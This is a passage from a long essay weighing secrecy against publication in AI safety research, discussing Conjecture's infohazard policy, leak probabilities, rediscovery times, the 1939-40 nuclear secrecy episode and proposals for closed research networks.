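The last two are what Bostrom calls attention hazards. Most published techniques turn out to be useless, so if outsiders learn that a competent team has chosen one, they know which to try first.

All five examples are about training speed, although the policy covers anything that directly advances the capabilities of general AI. The word "directly" excludes a lot of research. The induction heads paper, for example, did not present a faster way to train models. Conjecture's staff might have counted it as a theory that leads to techniques, or they might have thought it harmless.

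Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements repeating the policy. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job. The coordinator would decide whether a leak was intentional, and the people who knew the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy himself came under suspicion, Alfour would judge the case, perhaps with outside help. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, particularly in the first few months, because it wanted people to report them. The whole company would discuss the policy every quarter, and project leaders would check that their access documents were up to date.

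### One project under the rules

Suppose a researcher at Conjecture is studying which parts of a small language model settle early in training, as part of a public interpretability project. She finds that freezing those parts once they have settled cuts training time by a third.

A Conjecture researcher who finds a new technique for faster training should treat it as hazardous straight away. She should tell her project leader or Leahy in private, preferably aloud, because Conjecture wants people to avoid writing such things down where they can. It warns specifically about Google Docs, which keep deleted text in the editing history.

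She then asks Leahy to open a secret project. He and the project leader work out what information it covers, where that information already exists, who knows about it, who should know and which level to assign. She moves her notes and code to a folder that only people on the access list can open. If two colleagues saw the result at a meeting, she adds them to the list, even if they won't work on it further. The original project can stay public. Anything it has already published stays published, since Conjecture treats publication as irreversible and withdrawing a post might draw attention to it.

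A month later she wants help from a colleague who knows more about hardware. She discusses this with the project leader, then tells everyone on the list so they can object. If someone objects, Leahy decides. If nobody does, he can still veto the addition, but is supposed to do so only if he knows something about it that the others don't.

At a conference, she meets someone thinking along the same lines whom she may never see again. She can listen but can't discuss her own work until she has gone through the process. Conjecture described this delay as "a feature and not a bug".

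She would also like to publish what she has learned about which parts of a model stop changing early, leaving out the trick. The people who know the secret can agree in writing to whitelist that finding, but this only makes it private, so she would need another round of approval to publish it. The harder problem is that a good engineer who reads the finding may well think of freezing those parts. Like the work on induction heads, the finding is useful for both alignment and capabilities.

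The members would apparently have to agree twice to publish everything, because the rules have no direct step from secret to public. They would also have to consult the trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, but had not yet confirmed anyone. It didn't define a "strong majority", so if all four served, it is unclear whether three would be enough.

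The rules also don't tell these people how to decide. One reader, who wanted a way to tell which ideas are infohazards and why, complained that Conjecture had written a "process document" with only the five examples as guidance. This is a fair criticism. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's comparison, the trick by itself should stay secret, since it makes training cheaper without making models safer. But the finding behind it is harder to judge, and Conjecture's researchers would have to find their own way to compare its benefits with its risks.

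Even deciding what to make secret at the start would be somewhat difficult. The general rule would make almost all interpretability projects secret, because nearly any of them could conceivably lead to capabilities progress. Yet in one of its example scenarios, Conjecture advised that an employee could discuss an idea without treating it as secret if it was useful for alignment and unlikely to improve capabilities. In practice, this advice must have taken priority over the general rule, or Conjecture could hardly have started a public interpretability project.

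### The probability of a leak

Conjecture justified keeping secrets from its own staff with a short calculation. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, and people behave independently, then *n* people all keep them with probability *p*ⁿ. For 30 people this gives

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

0.90³⁰ ≈ 0.04

The figures match Conjecture's 74, 21 and 4 per cent. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company "will leak out", but this is too strong for the 74 per cent case, where they probably won't.

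Independence means that knowing whether one person has leaked wouldn't help to predict whether another will. Colleagues are unlikely to be independent in this sense, because they share the same training, managers and habits. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a careful culture, in which each person is 99 per cent reliable, or a careless one, in which each is 91 per cent reliable. The average reliability is 95 per cent, which under independence would give a 21 per cent chance that all 30 people keep the secrets. The chance is instead the average of 74 per cent for the careful culture and 6 per cent for the careless one, which is 40 per cent.

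Without any assumption about how people influence each other, the probability that nobody leaks could be as high as *p*, if the same circumstances would make everyone leak, or as low as 1 − 30(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative, if no two people would ever leak together. For 99 per cent reliability, the range is 70 to 99 per cent, so independence is close to the worst case. For 95 per cent reliability, the range is 0 to 95 per cent, so the calculation is of little use unless leaks are roughly independent.

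The calculation also doesn't specify a time period, though Conjecture noted elsewhere that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret for one year, and the years are independent too, the chance that all 30 people keep their secrets for ten years is about 5 per cent.

Dividing the secrets among small groups helps by limiting what a leak exposes, rather than by making a leak less likely, as the calculation might suggest. Take six secrets and 30 people who are each 95 per cent reliable, leaving aside the coordinator. If everyone knows everything, there is a 79 per cent chance that somebody leaks. If a different group of five knows each secret, each secret has a 77 per cent chance of staying secret, but the chance that at least one of the six gets out is still 79 per cent. Assuming that anyone who leaks reveals all they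 know, dividing the secrets cuts the expected number exposed from 4.7 to 1.4.

Small groups may also make people less reliable. Conjecture described its staff as generally young and mostly immigrants, who socialised mostly with colleagues, largely by talking about their projects. It thought stressed or isolated people were more likely to leak, especially if their main project was secret, long-running or frightening, or if their trusted friends didn't know about it. Five isolated people who are each 90 per cent reliable have a 59 per cent chance of keeping a secret, compared with 74 per cent for 30 contented people who are each 99 per cent reliable.

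Conjecture considered several remedies but guaranteed none of them. They included making sure nobody had only secret work, and letting a trusted person know enough about a project to offer emotional support but not how it worked. Conjecture also thought that the difficulty of keeping secrets "should be embraced" and that by default it should not employ people who found it too hard. This fits poorly with the remedies, because Conjecture needed to know who was struggling with secrecy, and employees who expect to lose their job for struggling are less likely to admit it.

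The calculation covers leaks caused by accident or indiscretion, and Conjecture said that the policy was not meant to stop spies. The calculation also treats every leak alike, although telling a partner about a project is much less likely to speed up AI than telling an engineer at a large laboratory. Conjecture answered that anyone who hears a secret could pass it on, and it advised employees to avoid bragging, "especially to romantic interests".

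### Objections

Much of the early criticism was about speed. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, disliked the requirement that everyone on a project agree before it became more open. The commenter suggested making one person responsible for the decision, perhaps with a veto for any group above a certain size. The commenter also expected outside reviewers to take months over what should take days, and proposed asking them to promise an answer within a month.

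The coordinator could also become a bottleneck. The same commenter imagined a project finishing two months later than it could have because getting the coordinator's attention was so much trouble that the team was slow to bring in useful colleagues. The commenter suggested deadlines for the coordinator's replies: the same day for questions about sharing a private project, two days for requests to add someone to a secret project, and five working days for requests to change a project's level. These deadlines would not reduce Conjecture's secrecy. Some delay was intended to give people time to think, but leaving requests unread doesn't serve that purpose.

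Conjecture's rules would also leave Leahy as the only person who knew everything. The commenter doubted that Leahy could think well about the company's whole strategy without anyone to discuss it with, and recommended giving a second person full access. By the leak calculation, this would add little risk, since a second person who is 99 per cent reliable would multiply the chance of keeping everything secret by 0.99.

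Another reader pointed out that the more people at Conjecture know a secret, the harder it is to make it private, because each of them has to agree. If each would agree with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, three people will all agree 73 per cent of the time and twenty people only 12 per cent. The same calculation applies to leaks, so the most widely known secrets are both the most likely to leak and the hardest to release deliberately. Two people working alone need only persuade each other and the coordinator. The reader wanted the required number of votes to grow more slowly than the group, which would make large groups less rigid and give each member of a small group less power.

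Some readers were more worried about conversations with outsiders. One recommended preparing approved statements about the company's capabilities, so that employees could rehearse them instead of working out on the spot what an answer might reveal. Another asked how to convince a friend that powerful AI is near when the most persuasive evidence might be what had to stay secret. The rules aren't much help to an employee in this position. Conjecture wanted staff to acknowledge the policy if asked directly, but otherwise to avoid implying that they knew any infohazards.

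In *The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics said that, as far as they knew, the policy had no legal force and Conjecture's leaders could drop it whenever they liked. They also said that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other, first founding an organisation that did everything in public and then one with unusually strict nondisclosure, without much new evidence or public explanation. A defender replied that attacking people's character for this discourages them from changing their minds in public. The critics answered that changing one's mind is commendable, but that Leahy might do it again.

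If Leahy's account of EleutherAI is accurate, the critics exaggerated the change. He had also given some public explanation. Their point about enforcement is stronger. A company can normally release employees from a nondisclosure agreement, so the agreement doesn't stop the company's leaders from publishing. The outside reviewers were the main safeguard against that, but they would see a project only if Conjecture decided to consult them.

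The policy also doesn't prevent Conjecture from using what it keeps secret. If Conjecture discovered a faster way to train models, it could train its own models that way while keeping the method secret, and the fourth presumptive infohazard assumes it might train them with published techniques too. The effect on AI progress would be slight for a small company, but a leading laboratory with the same rules could hide its discoveries from competitors and still use them to advance capabilities as fast as it liked.

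### What happened afterwards

Conjecture continued to publish research. Its early interpretability work included the "polytope lens", which studies a network by dividing its activity into regions where the network behaves linearly, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into more readable features. It also published on the structure of weight matrices and on the idea that language models are best understood as simulators of the people and processes that produce text. Outsiders assumed that Conjecture held other work back, but they can't tell how much, or whether any of it was dangerous. Hobbhahn and Chan later considered work on sparse features relatively low-risk, so Conjecture's releases are at least consistent with careful selection.

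A reader had asked for a report after six months on how the policy was working, and joked that Conjecture might have trouble writing one without leaking. The visible changes to the rules are minor. The edition of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) on the company's website still has the original date but was evidently revised later. It identifies the coordinator's successors by job title in one place and by first name in another. In the original, Conjecture promised to revisit the rule on starting projects as secrets "after some months of trialing this policy" and write better guidelines. The later edition omits that promise and keeps the rule word for word.

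The policy also no longer names the possible outside reviewers. It still requires their approval and refers to a list of trusted sources "above", but there is no list. Conjecture may have kept the names in an internal version. Without them, outsiders can't check whether the reviewers were independent of the company, or whether Conjecture ever appointed any.

Conjecture published the policy partly to get other organisations to adopt similar ones, so that their researchers could speak more freely to each other. It later reported that many had expressed support but none had publicly committed to anything like it. Some had their own rules. Anthropic said that it considered no research area automatically safe to publish, weighed each release's safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and formally reviewed difficult cases. Anthropic therefore has a standard for deciding what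 to publish, which Conjecture's policy lacks, but it revealed much less than Conjecture about who decides and how.

By 2023 Conjecture had shifted from interpretability towards "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow. Leahy also spent more time on politics. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, and worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director.

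The published rules don't cover that situation. They have no date on which secrets expire, and the line of succession works only if there is still a company to coordinate. In 2022 Conjecture thought long-term secrecy would matter less because powerful AI was probably not many years away. Four years later, anyone who still remembers a secret project has to decide what to do with it without the coordinator, the quarterly meetings or the threat of dismissal.

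## Whether secrecy slows safety more than it slows capabilities

MIRI and Conjecture both accepted that secrecy would slow down other safety researchers. Their critics think it would slow safety research more than capabilities research, leaving less time to spare. The critics argue that safety researchers are few and work in scattered groups, so they lose a lot when one group withholds a result. They say the much larger capabilities field loses little and would soon find the same result itself. They add that interpretability tools become good only when many people use them, that open work attracts academics, and that nobody can check a claim if its evidence is private.

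### The size of the two fields

The earlier example had 100 interpretability researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers. A labour-saving result would speed up both fields equally only if it saved the capabilities field 100 years of work for every year it saved the interpretability field.

The real ratio depends on who is counted. A count posted on LessWrong in 2025 found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, based on staff numbers estimated from websites, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader noticed that its author kept revising old figures upwards, and suspected that the true number was 50 to 100 per cent higher.

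Counts of capabilities researchers are rougher. AAAI, a large annual AI conference, received submissions from more than 75,000 authors for its 2026 meeting. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) mentions 20,518 reviewers. A comment in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, gives only a ratio of more than ten to one. The table compares these figures and Steiner's earlier guess with a safety field of 600.

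| Stand-in for the capabilities field | People | How many times more labour the result must save in capabilities to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on AI (Steiner's guess) | 300,000 | 500 |
| Authors submitting to AAAI's 2026 conference | 75,000 | 125 |
| Reviewers for NeurIPS 2025 | 20,518 | 34 |
| Capabilities researchers and engineers (Alignment Forum comment) | – | more than 10 |

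The lower ratios are probably more relevant. Conference authors include students, people who apply AI to narrow problems, and some safety researchers, while the people most likely to turn an interpretability finding into a stronger model work at a few companies. Counting only people at those companies also reduces the number of safety researchers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

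Any number of readers can use an insight at once, so a large field doesn't dilute it in this way. If a share *u* of a field adopts a finding, and each adopter becomes more productive by a fraction *g*, the field speeds up by *ug*, whatever its size. If a finding makes its users 5 per cent more productive and half of each field adopts it, both fields speed up by 2.5 per cent, and the ratio of 125 no longer applies.

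A field's size can still matter because it affects the share of researchers who adopt a finding. A big field covers more subjects, so most of its members will have no use for any particular paper. If only one capabilities researcher in a hundred adopts the finding, capabilities research speeds up by 0.05 per cent, a fiftieth of the gain to safety. But a finding that becomes part of a standard layer or software library helps people who have never read the paper, as NVIDIA's use of Mamba layers shows.

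*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing AI laboratories, suggests that they would slow down if all of them published their capability findings immediately. None could then gain a private lead, and each would have to take into account all of the shared danger that its research added to. In an example with three laboratories, removing only the contest for a lead leaves research at 0.33 per cent of their effort. Openness lowers the effective figure to 0.06 per cent, the level they would choose together. A safety researcher can't bring this about by publishing a paper, because the result requires every laboratory to publish everything, and private research would give them a reason to hurry again.

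A LessWrong commenter argued that secrecy would slow safety research more than capabilities research. The commenter assumed that safety researchers are as good at capabilities research as the people who do it, and that those people outnumber them by more than ten to one. On those assumptions, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10 per cent if every safety researcher switched to capabilities. Their accidental contribution should be smaller still, whereas an end to publishing might slow safety research by half.

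The 50 per cent figure was only a supposition, but the upper limit on the harm is useful. Someone replied that RLHF had helped capabilities out of proportion to the effort spent on it. The commenter doubted that, and thought safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by working on capabilities directly. Another reader disliked the method because a calculation with a few round multipliers can leave out what people already know about a particular case.

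*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes a similar model by Paul Christiano. It has three quantities:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of AI researchers. Christiano guessed 1 to 10 per cent.
- *B* is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities. He guessed 10 per cent.
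- *C* is the harm of getting capabilities a month sooner, divided by the benefit of getting safety research a month sooner. He guessed 10.

The harm from side effects, as a share of the benefit of safety research, is then *A* × *B* × *C*, or between 1 and 10 per cent. If *A* is 1 per cent, the harm equals the benefit only when *B* is 10, which means safety researchers would have to advance capabilities ten times as fast by accident as they could on purpose.

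The earlier formula for the margin makes *C* equal to 1, because a month lost and a month gained cancel out. People who fear side effects might choose a larger *C*. Christiano did so because faster capabilities also leave less time for other useful preparation. A better objection is that *B* is an average, while a decision about publishing is always about one paper, for which *B* could be far above 10 per cent. The post adapts the model to single publications, but its author thought that hard numbers were "essentially impossible to conjure". The author later endorsed the post less strongly, after coming to agree with Neel Nanda that newcomers worry too much and can't judge the danger well.

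One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that alignment would be harder to solve if nobody published, but still preferred that to the status quo. The writer argued that alignment needs more work done in sequence than capabilities does, so a lost month is harder to make up. But if one group has to finish a step before another can begin the next, keeping the first step private holds up everything after it. The writer's argument therefore works best for a single group that can take all the steps itself.

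### How soon others would find the same thing

Withholding a result slows capabilities research only until somebody else finds it. When Christiano claims that companies would have developed RLHF anyway, he is claiming that they would have done so soon. If a result would speed up capabilities research by a fraction *g*, and others would find it after a time *r*, withholding it delays capabilities by about *gr*.

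| Time until rediscovery | Delay if the result speeds up research by 1 per cent | Delay if it speeds up research by 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3 days | 1.5 days |
| Three years | 11 days | 55 days |

If others would rediscover a result within a month, almost any benefit to safety would justify publishing it. Secrecy about an important result could matter a good deal if rediscovery would take three years, but 5 per cent is a large effect for one paper. Over three years it amounts to a delay of 55 days, which is about the low end of Habryka's estimate for the whole effect of ChatGPT.

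The formula assumes that a result speeds up research for as long as researchers have it. Some results instead give a single jump, such as a trick that halves the cost of training any model. If others find the trick before anyone trains the first dangerous model, that model costs half as much whether or not the trick was published, so withholding it hasn't delayed the model. Secrecy would matter only if it lasted nearly until that model was trained, or if publishing would have made earlier models cheaper and so brought in money and users that sped up later research.

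Safety researchers lose time in the same way. If the result would speed up their work by a fraction *s*, and they will take a time *q* to find it themselves, they lose *sq*. If a month counts equally in both fields, withholding helps only when

*gr* > *sq*

If each field makes discoveries at a rate proportional to its size, a result that 10,000 capabilities researchers would find in a month would take 100 safety researchers about 100 months. The argument from field size therefore does apply to insights. A larger field may gain just as much from using an insight, but it depends less on others publishing it.

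But rediscovery depends on how many people are looking in the right place. Few capabilities researchers study what individual attention heads do, so even a very large field might take years to find what a small interpretability team finds in months. If the people who rediscover a result publish it, safety researchers may also learn of it immediately. Then *q* is no longer than *r*, and if the two are equal, the decision depends only on whether *g* is larger than *s*. If a company rediscovers the result and keeps it secret, safety researchers elsewhere keep waiting.

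Outsiders often can't estimate *r* because they don't know what companies have already found. One commenter thought people outside the large laboratories easily overestimate how new their insights are, since so much frontier research is secret. For some results *r* is already zero, so withholding them slows safety research without slowing capabilities.

Another commenter argued that high-level ideas are worth little because there are too many of them, and researchers ignore most until they see strong evidence or someone they respect endorses them. On this view, knowing which ideas are correct is what's valuable. If so, loose speculation on a forum is less worrying than a paper with careful experiments, which supplies the evidence that other people lack but is also the kind of work that helps safety researchers most.

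AI systems that do research probably shorten *r*, because they can test so many ideas. The agents that Chen and colleagues built beat human researchers' ideas within hours, but they were searching for methods to raise a known score. Finding an explanation that nobody has thought to look for may be much harder to automate. A more direct test would be to give agents a model trained only on text from before a discovery and measure how long they take to make it. If AI made rediscovery ten times faster, three years would become less than four months, and the 55-day delay in the table would fall to 5.5 days.

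AI can also make publishing riskier. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas et al., 2026) reported that AI can already contribute usefully to peer review across a whole conference, based on a trial at AAAI's 2026 meeting, where roughly 23,000 papers went to review. A company could use similar systems to read every safety paper and try out whatever looked useful. A paper that only forty people would once have read could then reach the engineers most able to use it. Withholding the paper would gain less time than before, but publishing it before anyone else had the result would do more harm.

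### Tools that improve through use

People who argue for secrecy often treat research as a series of insights. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post quoted the LessWrong writer 1a3orn, who thought this view makes the drawbacks of secrecy look smaller than they are. Interpretability researchers also make tools, which get better because people use them.

1a3orn compared interpretability with cars, guns and software for deep learning. PyTorch, a library that many researchers use to build neural networks, improved because thousands of people contributed code, complained, added options and corrected the documentation. Each change might improve one quality by only 10 per cent, but seven such changes nearly double it. If alignment depends on one big insight, a closed group might find it without much loss, but such a group would probably never produce an excellent interpretability package that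 every PyTorch user has installed, if that is what alignment requires.

1a3orn accepted that such a package would probably speed up capabilities, and compared two worlds five years later. In one, capabilities are six months further ahead, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so to improve them. In the other, capabilities are six months behind, and the libraries don't exist. 1a3orn preferred the first, but admitted that the framing could be wrong and that progress must come from some mixture of insights and tools.

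This would be a good trade only if the libraries took more than six months off the time needed to solve alignment, or prevented disasters in some other way. That depends on whether people would actually inspect their models, and on what they would look for. Most PyTorch users are not trying to detect deception. They would report the faults that kept them from improving their products, so the package would improve fastest at helping with that. The many users who make the tool good would therefore also turn it into a capabilities tool.

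This doesn't defeat the argument, because safety researchers could still build on a reliable package that someone else had paid to maintain. Even a LessWrong writer who advocated keeping research private made an exception for interpretability tools, because some routes to alignment would require many people to use them.

How much harm secrecy does depends partly on the kind of work. It does less harm to a theorem, whose truth doesn't depend on how many people know it, than to a debugging tool, which will have a lot of bugs if only five people use it.

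### Academics and other newcomers

Publishing also brings people into the field. One commenter who had talked to experienced academics found that many considered mechanistic interpretability too ambitious. Academics need publications and citations, so they tend to choose problems where they expect progress. Published successes could change their minds. Another commenter feared that if researchers stopped publishing, outsiders would assume the worst about the field and possible recruits would see no community to join. MIRI had expected its own secrecy rule to make hiring harder for similar reasons.

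The best reply is that papers attract people to both safety and capabilities work, as James Payor said of the induction heads research and Hyena. A newcomer's effect on the balance between the two also depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who moves from ordinary capabilities research to dual-use interpretability probably improves it. A mathematician or physicist who would otherwise have stayed out of AI brings new skill to both, so their effect depends more on which problems they choose.

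Openness hasn't clearly narrowed the gap between safety and capabilities research. The count of safety researchers fits growth of about 21 per cent a year, and a commenter estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 per cent. The comparison is poor because the count uses each organisation's current staff numbers for all its past years, which makes the early safety field look too large and its growth too slow. We also can't tell how fast safety research would have grown if its papers had been secret.

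Recruiting academics may help with policy as well as research. One commenter, who thought current publishing habits were mostly fine, believed that academics' support had been important for AI policy. If so, a field that stopped publishing would also lose influence over rules that could slow AI down. People who want secrecy to gain time for policy have to weigh this loss too.

### Claims that nobody can check

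An unpublished result can be wrong without anyone noticing, and when private research fails, as MIRI's did, outsiders can't help find the cause. An unnoticed error is more dangerous if a company relies on a private safety result when it decides to release a model.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws on the history of computer security. Companies often tried to stop outsiders from studying their products, and some still threaten legal action. The paper argues that an active research community with access to a system can make it more robust, and that such a community doesn't disappear when it is ignored.

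The comparison with computer security fits some safety research better than the rest. If a researcher reports a security hole, the company can fix it, which makes the report much less useful to attackers. The same is true of a report that a safety method fails. But a finding about how to train models more cheaply stays useful to everyone who reads it, because there is no flaw to fix.

Checking a claim may not require full publication. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points to drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods private but publish trial protocols, analysis plans, and records of harmful side effects. The paper proposes something similar for alignment, with the strictest requirements for claims that will affect decisions about releasing or governing AI.

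An outside group could check a claim such as "our method halves the rate of deception" by testing the model before and after training, without learning how the method works. This kind of check works less well for an explanation of what a network is doing, because the explanation is itself the result. To check that induction heads cause in-context learning, for example, a reviewer has to know what induction heads are. For research like that, a secretive organisation has to choose between sharing its findings with reviewers and leaving the claim unchecked.

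### Uranium and graphite in 1939 and 1940

Nuclear physics offers the best-known test of whether scientists can withhold dangerous results. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart, draws on letters and interviews to describe how one attempt failed and another succeeded a year later.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split may release more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction grows only if, on average, more than one neutron from each split causes another split. Szilard patented the general idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He thought a bomb based on it might be thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. British physicists gave him little support, partly because the reactions he then had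 in mind couldn't work and partly because they found scientific secrecy alien.

In January 1939 news reached New York that German chemists had split uranium. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both wanted to be cautious, but to Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst. Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might send a telegram if American physicists agreed on a plan. No telegram came for weeks, and Joliot's group published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

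OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, recounts that two teams at Columbia and Joliot's team in Paris all reached this result in March 1939. The experiment was difficult, and Weart found that only Columbia and Paris were attempting it. Although Columbia had only one competitor, keeping the result secret there would have gained almost no time, because Paris reached it the same month.

Szilard and his friends then proposed that journals accept papers on the subject, to establish who made each discovery first, but delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately. Fermi reluctantly agreed to wait while Columbia considered the matter. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

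Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle, and because he and his colleagues expected someone else to break the agreement and take the credit. Without that credit, they might not get money to develop nuclear power. They also didn't believe that copies circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. A mistaken news story gave them another reason to refuse by implying that Americans had already published the same discovery. In April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to write to their governments.

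Some of the most valuable secrets came after Joliot's refusal, although MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study of Szilard, treats that refusal as largely the end of the effort. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few. This made carbon suitable as a *moderator*, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia who had earlier called secrecy hopeless, changed his mind and persuaded Fermi to withhold it.

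German scientists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing the American value might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. His caution is justified, because carbon would have helped the Germans build a reactor but would not have given them a bomb.

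The measurement was also hard to repeat. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that a US advisory committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite, a form of carbon, and 50 tons of uranium oxide to measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The graphite had to be pure, because boron absorbs neutrons strongly and even a careful measurement of graphite containing it can give the wrong answer. The Nuclear Museum credits Szilard with helping to identify boron as a key impurity and working with suppliers to deal with it.

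This is good evidence that secrecy can work, but it also supports the critics' point about checking. The Germans kept believing a wrong number partly because nobody published the right one. An isolated group of alignment researchers could make the same kind of mistake and abandon a method that works.

In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissile element, later named plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that process because they hadn't realized it was relevant to bombs. The outcry over their paper helped settle whether to withhold such work. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun asking journals to send papers on uranium to a committee of scientists. The committee released the harmless papers and circulated the others to a limited group. Breit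 expected the withheld papers to be published eventually with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, with no help from the government.

Weart's partial list of unpublished discoveries shows how much rediscovery times can differ. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union worked out that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator, so nobody gained much time by withholding that result. Weart lists only American scientists for the carbon measurement and the plutonium prediction.

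Several things that helped Breit are missing in AI research. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one journal editor, while AI researchers can post a paper online in minutes. Germany had just defeated France, so even Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, who had opposed secrecy rules six months earlier, accepted them. Physicists could also see fairly clearly which facts would help to build a bomb. An alignment researcher usually has to guess, and may publish something dangerous without recognising it, as the Berkeley physicists did.

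The physicists also had an easier goal than most alignment researchers who favour secrecy, who want to delay everyone, including the companies in their own country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) distinguishes the fear that shared safety research will advance AI everywhere from the fear that it will help a particular rival. Szilard's fear was of the second kind. He wanted to keep results from Germany while physicists on his own side carried on. Withholding the carbon value did not delay the Americans, who already had it and went on to build the bomb.

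Some AI results resemble the carbon measurement. A company might spend a fortune training a large model and find that a promising method fails at that scale, or that an unpromising one works. Others would need similar resources to find out, and might get the wrong answer if they tried it cheaply. But most safety researchers outside the companies work with small models, and anyone with a modest budget can repeat what they do. Much of their work is more like the discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which researchers in two cities made at almost the same time.

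## Options between full publication and secrecy

The physicists of 1940 kept sharing results with each other while withholding them from everyone else, and alignment researchers have proposed several similar arrangements. The strictest is from Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher who thinks nearly any idea about AI could be an exfohazard, meaning information that is dangerous if it spreads. Leake proposes that people discuss their research only in private, with other alignment researchers they trust, and that LessWrong become mainly a place for learning to reason well. Leake hopes that anyone who learned to think clearly enough to build superintelligence would first realise that building it was a bad idea.

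Leake thinks people should publish a result only if it helps alignment more than capabilities, and that almost no results do. Any plan for an aligned AI is a few changes away from a plan for an unaligned one, and people who carry it out carelessly will get an unaligned AI. Leake also rejects the excuse that an idea is already public, because mentioning it again can still create an attention hazard.

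Leake also suspects that alignment researchers are better than capabilities researchers at working out what they need, and so gain less from reading other people's ideas. This seems doubtful, because careful reasoning can't replace experiments they haven't run, and small groups with little computing power have the most to learn from other people's experiments.

Under this proposal each author decides alone whether to publish, with no outside enforcement. Suppose five people have the same dangerous idea, and each is 80 per cent likely to keep quiet, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and anyone who does publish probably underestimates the danger.

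The proposal also depends on a way to share work privately, which Leake concedes alignment researchers don't have. Leake advises them to keep their ideas to themselves and, if they find this too hard, to stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game. Well-connected researchers could still talk to their friends, but a student who knows nobody would learn very little and have no one to point out mistakes.

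### A closed network

In 2023, Nate Soares suggested a network across organisations whose members would share interpretability results freely with each other and promise not to use them to push the capabilities frontier. Only findings that could significantly advance capabilities would have to stay inside the network. He thought the field wasn't close to such findings yet and that secrecy would hinder its growth, so most work could remain public for now. He also thought it was much more important to stop people from publishing outright capabilities research.

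In his signed opinion for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Soares described a stricter version, which he would create if he had "magic coordination powers". The whole interpretability community would promise to close its research to the outside world, and would keep that promise until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. He didn't say who would decide when that time had come.

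Soares's milder version would let researchers decide for themselves whether a finding was dangerous enough to keep inside the network. He proposed no penalty for breaking the promise. The network could expel a member who broke it, but that would only cut them off from later results.

It is also hard to decide who should belong to such a network. Sharkey and colleagues wrote their survey with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities, and research groups such as Apollo Research and METR, so interpretability researchers at rival organisations can work together. But including company staff would bring the network's most dangerous findings into companies that train frontier models, while excluding them would lose some of the field's most experienced people. Academics would find it hard to join because they need publications. The Melbourne commenter who favoured recruiting academics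 aggressively expected that success would dilute LessWrong's influence over how the field publishes.

Lucius Bushnaq suggested honour-based nondisclosure agreements, which would be easier to start with. He would have liked proper contracts and vetting, but thought researchers could at least make it normal to promise confidentiality without legal force. Two people at different organisations could make such an agreement in one conversation. Whoever has the result decides who hears it, and the only penalty for a leak is a damaged reputation.

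That penalty works only if someone notices the leak. If a company starts using the trick a few months later, it may be impossible to tell whether a friend passed it on or the company's engineers found it themselves. Keeping the promise could also be awkward for someone whose employer expects staff to share useful ideas.

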